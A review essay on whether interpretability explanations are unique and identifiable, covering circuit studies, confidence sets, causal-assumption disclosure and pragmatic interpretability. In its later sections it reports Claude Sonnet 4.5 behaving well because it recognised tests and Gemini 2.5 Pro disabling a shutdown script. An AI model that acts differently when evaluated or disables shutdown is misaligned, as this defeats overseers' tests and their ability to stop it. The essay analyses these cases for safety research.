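Two different circuits may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and must supply the next word. They used the same method to find every circuit and varied how common the words were.

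In the largest model, two circuits found with different samples of equally common words shared on average only 38% of the connections that appeared in either. Yet a circuit found with one sample was almost exactly as accurate on another. Connections selected for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on their own range. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search samples from an equivalence class of circuits that perform the same computation. When they trained small networks to follow different rules after different cues, the same tests detected the difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

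Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because they get different prompts right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The same difficulty affects one of the results that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and at those rates they would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The paper's evidence from exchanging connections is stronger. Even unrelated errors would not prove that two circuits compute differently, since the activations that researchers substitute for the rest of the network can also cause errors.

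Both studies can be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compared circuits from one method, whereas the circuits Mahale paired often came from different methods or types of ablation. One method may keep producing interchangeable circuits while another produces circuits that behave differently.

For a single method, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Requiring connections to appear in all five was too strict, and in the largest model recovered only 14% of that accuracy. If a network has several routes to the same answer, a working circuit needs at least one of them, but any one will do. The connections that all valid circuits share may therefore not form a valid circuit,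 so reporting only those connections can leave out something essential.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when a probe trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

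As a minimum safeguard, they recommend applying the same method to a network with random weights and testing whether the trained network gives a better result. They also ask researchers to specify which causal questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. An explanation is identified if it alone has the lowest average error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in harmless ways, such as notation. Researchers would report a confidence set of explanations, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single explanation.

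An ordinary confidence set covers only sampling error, which can be substantial. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux, Portet and Maxime Peyrard found in a separate 2025 paper that gradient-based scores for selecting circuits vary widely across inputs. But in Mahale's experiment, fixing the sample of prompts reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, so a confidence set calculated by resampling prompts under one specification would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

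A probability distribution over explanations depends on the prior, as it does for economists who use sign restrictions. Méloux and colleagues expect the distribution to remain spread across explanations that fit equally well. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the distribution will remain spread across them only if the prior was. If a researcher's prior strongly favours sparse circuits, the result may look precise even though the data did not narrow the choice.

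## Stating assumptions, and whether an explanation must be unique

Readers can discount a prior they find implausible only if the researcher states it. Economists expect anyone who makes a causal claim to say which assumptions identify the effect, and in May 2026 Lin and Liu proposed that interpretability researchers do the same. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as the change in output after a patch, measures what happened in an experiment. To claim that the patched part is the model's mechanism, a researcher also needs a reason to think the result would have been different if a rival explanation were true.

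Under the proposal, researchers who make causal claims would do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it.
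5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu also list assumptions that common methods require.

| Method | What researchers usually report | What they must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The patched parts include every causal pathway, the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest |
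| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is activated | The dictionary recovers the network's true features, each feature is indivisible and stands for one concept, and none that matter are missing |
| Causal abstraction | Accuracy of interchange interventions | The match between network and algorithm survives intervention, and the search has found a genuine alignment |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The concept occupies a few neurons or a small subspace, the ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

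Several of these assumptions just restate the conclusion. Koopmans assumed that rainfall does not affect demand, which gave him a reason to believe that his curve was the demand curve. If he had simply assumed that it was the demand curve, his critics would have had nothing to examine. Assuming that a dictionary recovers the true features has the same problem. It would be more useful to state the assumptions that few features are active at once, that they occur in varied combinations and that the reconstruction error is small. For causal abstraction, the list omits the restriction to linear maps, without which every algorithm for a task can align with the network.

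Lin and Liu also overstate what follows if there is no single correct dictionary. They write that an SAE is then "arbitrary up to rotation" and that researchers cannot justify attributing causal effects to individual features. But rotating the axes usually changes the sparsity penalty, which is how the penalty selects among possible axes. Leask and colleagues, whom Lin and Liu cite, call an SAE's directions "privileged" because the directions could be moved from one SAE to another without any transformation. They found missing, merged and split features, which are different problems from rotation. Rotation better describes the minority of features that share a subspace across runs but not their directions. Even for those features, deleting a given direction has a definite effect, though it remains uncertain whether the network uses that direction as a unit.

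### How often researchers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu's main audit covers ten papers chosen to represent the four methods. A single coder found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating it from identification. Only two clearly distinguished validation metrics from identification, and both were mainly critiques of such metrics.

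In a larger audit, two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers. This is almost no evidence that the papers lack one, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections the main text contains. The coders agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and Cohen's kappa was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their proposal, since coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. But an unclear coding rule would cause the same disagreement.

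Joshi, Mueller and colleagues instead compared the rung of the causal ladder that each claim's wording implied with the rung that its method could support, using their set of 186 claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned the original labels under human oversight. By those labels, the wording was potentially too strong in 53.5% of claims, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as claims of uniqueness. When seven language models labelled the same claims under identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

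Much depends on how the word "encodes" is classified. The instructions place it on the counterfactual rung, so a researcher who trains a probe and writes that a layer encodes sentiment has made a claim two rungs above what the evidence supports. Yet the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe can support. The study is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but not that half the field's findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it that way. One paper in their calibration set used language stronger than its methods supported, even though several groups had replicated its findings.

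### One claim written out

A claim about another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows what a disclosure could add. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The paper says this revealed misalignment that the tests had missed.

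The experiment identifies how often the steered model misbehaves in these tests. The estimand is how often the unmodified model would misbehave in the same scenarios if it did not recognise them as tests. Lin and Liu's five requirements do not include stating the estimand, but without it nobody can tell which assumptions are necessary. In this case, the necessary assumptions might be the following.

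| Restriction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: subtracting the vector makes the model recognise fewer tests | The change in behaviour fits, and researchers can check how often the model mentions being tested | The steered model mentions it as often as before |
| Exclusion: subtracting the vector affects behaviour only by reducing recognition | Weak, since a vector named after one concept can also affect others | The vector increases misbehaviour in scenarios the model already believes are real, or random vectors of the same length have a similar effect |
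| Transfer, needed only for claims about real use: the scenarios resemble real use | Weak, since the model could tell that they were tests | The model behaves differently in realistic scenarios without the signs of a test |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally recognised every test and that steering stopped it from recognising 60% of them. The model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, so under the exclusion restriction all the misbehaviour comes from that 60%. Its rate of misbehaviour in those tests is 0.08/0.6, or about 13%. Nobody knows what it would have done in the other 40% if it had not recognised them, so its rate if it recognised none of the tests lies between 8% and 48%.

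If subtracting the vector directly causes misbehaviour in another g% of tests, perhaps by damaging the model's judgement, the lower limit falls to (8 − g)%. The evidence of hidden misalignment disappears once g reaches 8. But an auditor who only wants to know whether to trust the original 0% does not need the exact rate and only has to show that g is well below 8.

### Judging methods by results

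In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for a research programme that does not require a complete or unique explanation. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. They choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models where success would count as progress towards a larger safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. They support this approach with the Sonnet audit, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

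Nanda and colleagues came to this view through their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tried to improve how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, but they could not say what a smaller error would enable anyone to do. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which on the whole proved false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but have made them a lower priority.

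A false explanation can lead to useful actions. Sims conceded this about the forecasts of large macroeconomic models. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Reformers who believed it cleaned up cities, and health often improved, because the filth that smelled bad also carried microbes. But the theory would have given them no reason to suspect a contaminated well that smelled clean.

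Joshi and colleagues raise this kind of failure against the pragmatic programme, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, this detector scores as well as one that recognises deception itself. If only one lie in ten comes with an admission in real use, the detector misses the other nine. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

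McCormick uses Gregor Mendel's peas to show that a different experiment can help. Crossing plants that carry both versions of two traits produces round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory explains this ratio by how parents pass on hereditary factors. Under a rival theory, each pea is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents. Both theories predict the same proportions, including 56.25% round yellow peas, so no number of these crosses can separate them. But if a breeder crosses the same plants with wrinkled green ones, Mendel's theory predicts 25% of each type, while the rival still predicts 56.25% round yellow.

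The argument from Joshi and colleagues is therefore sound when researchers cannot test the conditions they care about. But researchers who can draw a random sample of real cases can measure a detector's accuracy without knowing how it works. The argument applies to Nanda and colleagues, who say they can rarely study their final goal directly because future models will differ from current ones.

The explanation need not be unique, as long as every explanation that the proxy task does not rule out makes the same prediction about the real task. Joshi and colleagues accept that requirements vary by task. A classifier can tolerate an invertible linear remixing of the activations. Steering may require only the right subspace, but editing a particular piece of knowledge may require the individual axes.

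Their main evidence against the pragmatic programme is less convincing. They attribute the failure of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data to a lack of identification. But ordinary linear probes aren't guaranteed to be identified either, and the SAE classifiers mostly failed to do better than simpler methods. Non-identification may explain why both fail, but it doesn't explain why the SAE classifiers do no better. It was also a proxy task that exposed the problem.

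Even the simplest methods can fail to rule out rival explanations. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they concluded that it had simply been confused. But a model that preferred to keep running and yielded to explicit orders would have behaved the same way. The experiment shows that clearer instructions solve the problem in this setting, but not why the model disabled the script before.

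### More than one correct explanation

Some philosophers question whether researchers should expect a single explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while someone studying the cell explains that step by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither description is the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues say that researchers who see a problem when a larger SAE splits one feature into several are assuming that a network has one true set of parts.

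Pluralism is a good answer when explanations differ in purpose or level of detail. A researcher can describe a network with features for "blue" and "square" or with a single feature for "blue square", and each may be more convenient for some task. Pluralism does not cover the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They fixed the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplifying the network, and called two explanations incompatible if they still proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

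Some of those conflicts come from assuming that an explanation must be unique. Two circuits can each be sufficient to produce a behaviour, and a contradiction arises only when someone calls one of them "the" circuit. Other conflicts don't depend on that assumption. A network cannot both compute "both inputs are true" and not compute it, even if different researchers find each claim useful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take an intermediate position. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, and that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed sparse, linear features. But they maintain that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can find. They define a faithful explanation as one that matches the network's activations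 at every layer as well as its output. This rules out an explanation that produces the same output through different intermediate steps. However, comparing an algorithm's steps with activations requires an alignment map, so whether an explanation counts as faithful again depends on which maps the researcher allows.

### Who defines the variables

Researchers must define their variables before they can infer causes, and no theorem provides the definitions. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued that whether obesity causes death is too vague a question to answer, because diet, surgery and illness can all reduce weight but affect survival differently. Some interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they say that part of a model makes it truthful. They conclude that every causal claim about a network depends on a subjective choice of variables.

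Researchers can choose different questions without making the answers subjective. Suppose a model sincerely repeats a common misconception. It is honest if honesty means saying what one believes, but not if honesty means saying what is true. Two researchers who use these definitions may find different directions in the same network, and both may be right because they have different estimands.

One proposed remedy is for researchers to publish a plain-language definition and a sample of texts that people have labelled by it, so that others can check the labels and dispute the definition. But agreement about the texts does not show that a network uses the variable, and neither does a plausible name for an SAE feature. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the texts may also fail to separate two concepts, for instance if the honest examples are always formal and the dishonest ones informal.

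### Whether disclosure would become boilerplate

Lin and Liu anticipate that authors might treat a section on assumptions as a formality, and they ask reviewers to distinguish serious statements from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for authors to copy into their papers, which could encourage perfunctory statements.

Economists' experience gives some reason for concern. The phrase "identification strategy" became common, but aid researchers still used the Egypt instrument, and statistical tests of instruments had little influence on applied work. In Ellis and Spiegler's model, a community that openly states its assumption can still become certain of a wrong answer. But critics of the quarter-of-birth study knew where to look because Angrist and Krueger had named their instrument. The effect of disclosure itself is hard to judge because economists were changing their research designs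 at the same time.

The requirement to say what would count against an assumption is the hardest to satisfy with standard wording. Any paper on activation patching could include the sentence "we assume that patching does not activate dormant pathways", but a statement that the Sonnet 4.5 result fails if random vectors also raise misbehaviour to 8% applies to one experiment, and a reviewer can ask to see the random-vector result. McCormick proposes a similar rule for scientists who use machine learning to discover mechanisms. They would have to describe at least one test that could rule out the proposed mechanism, and report the alternatives that remain if the evidence does not single one out.
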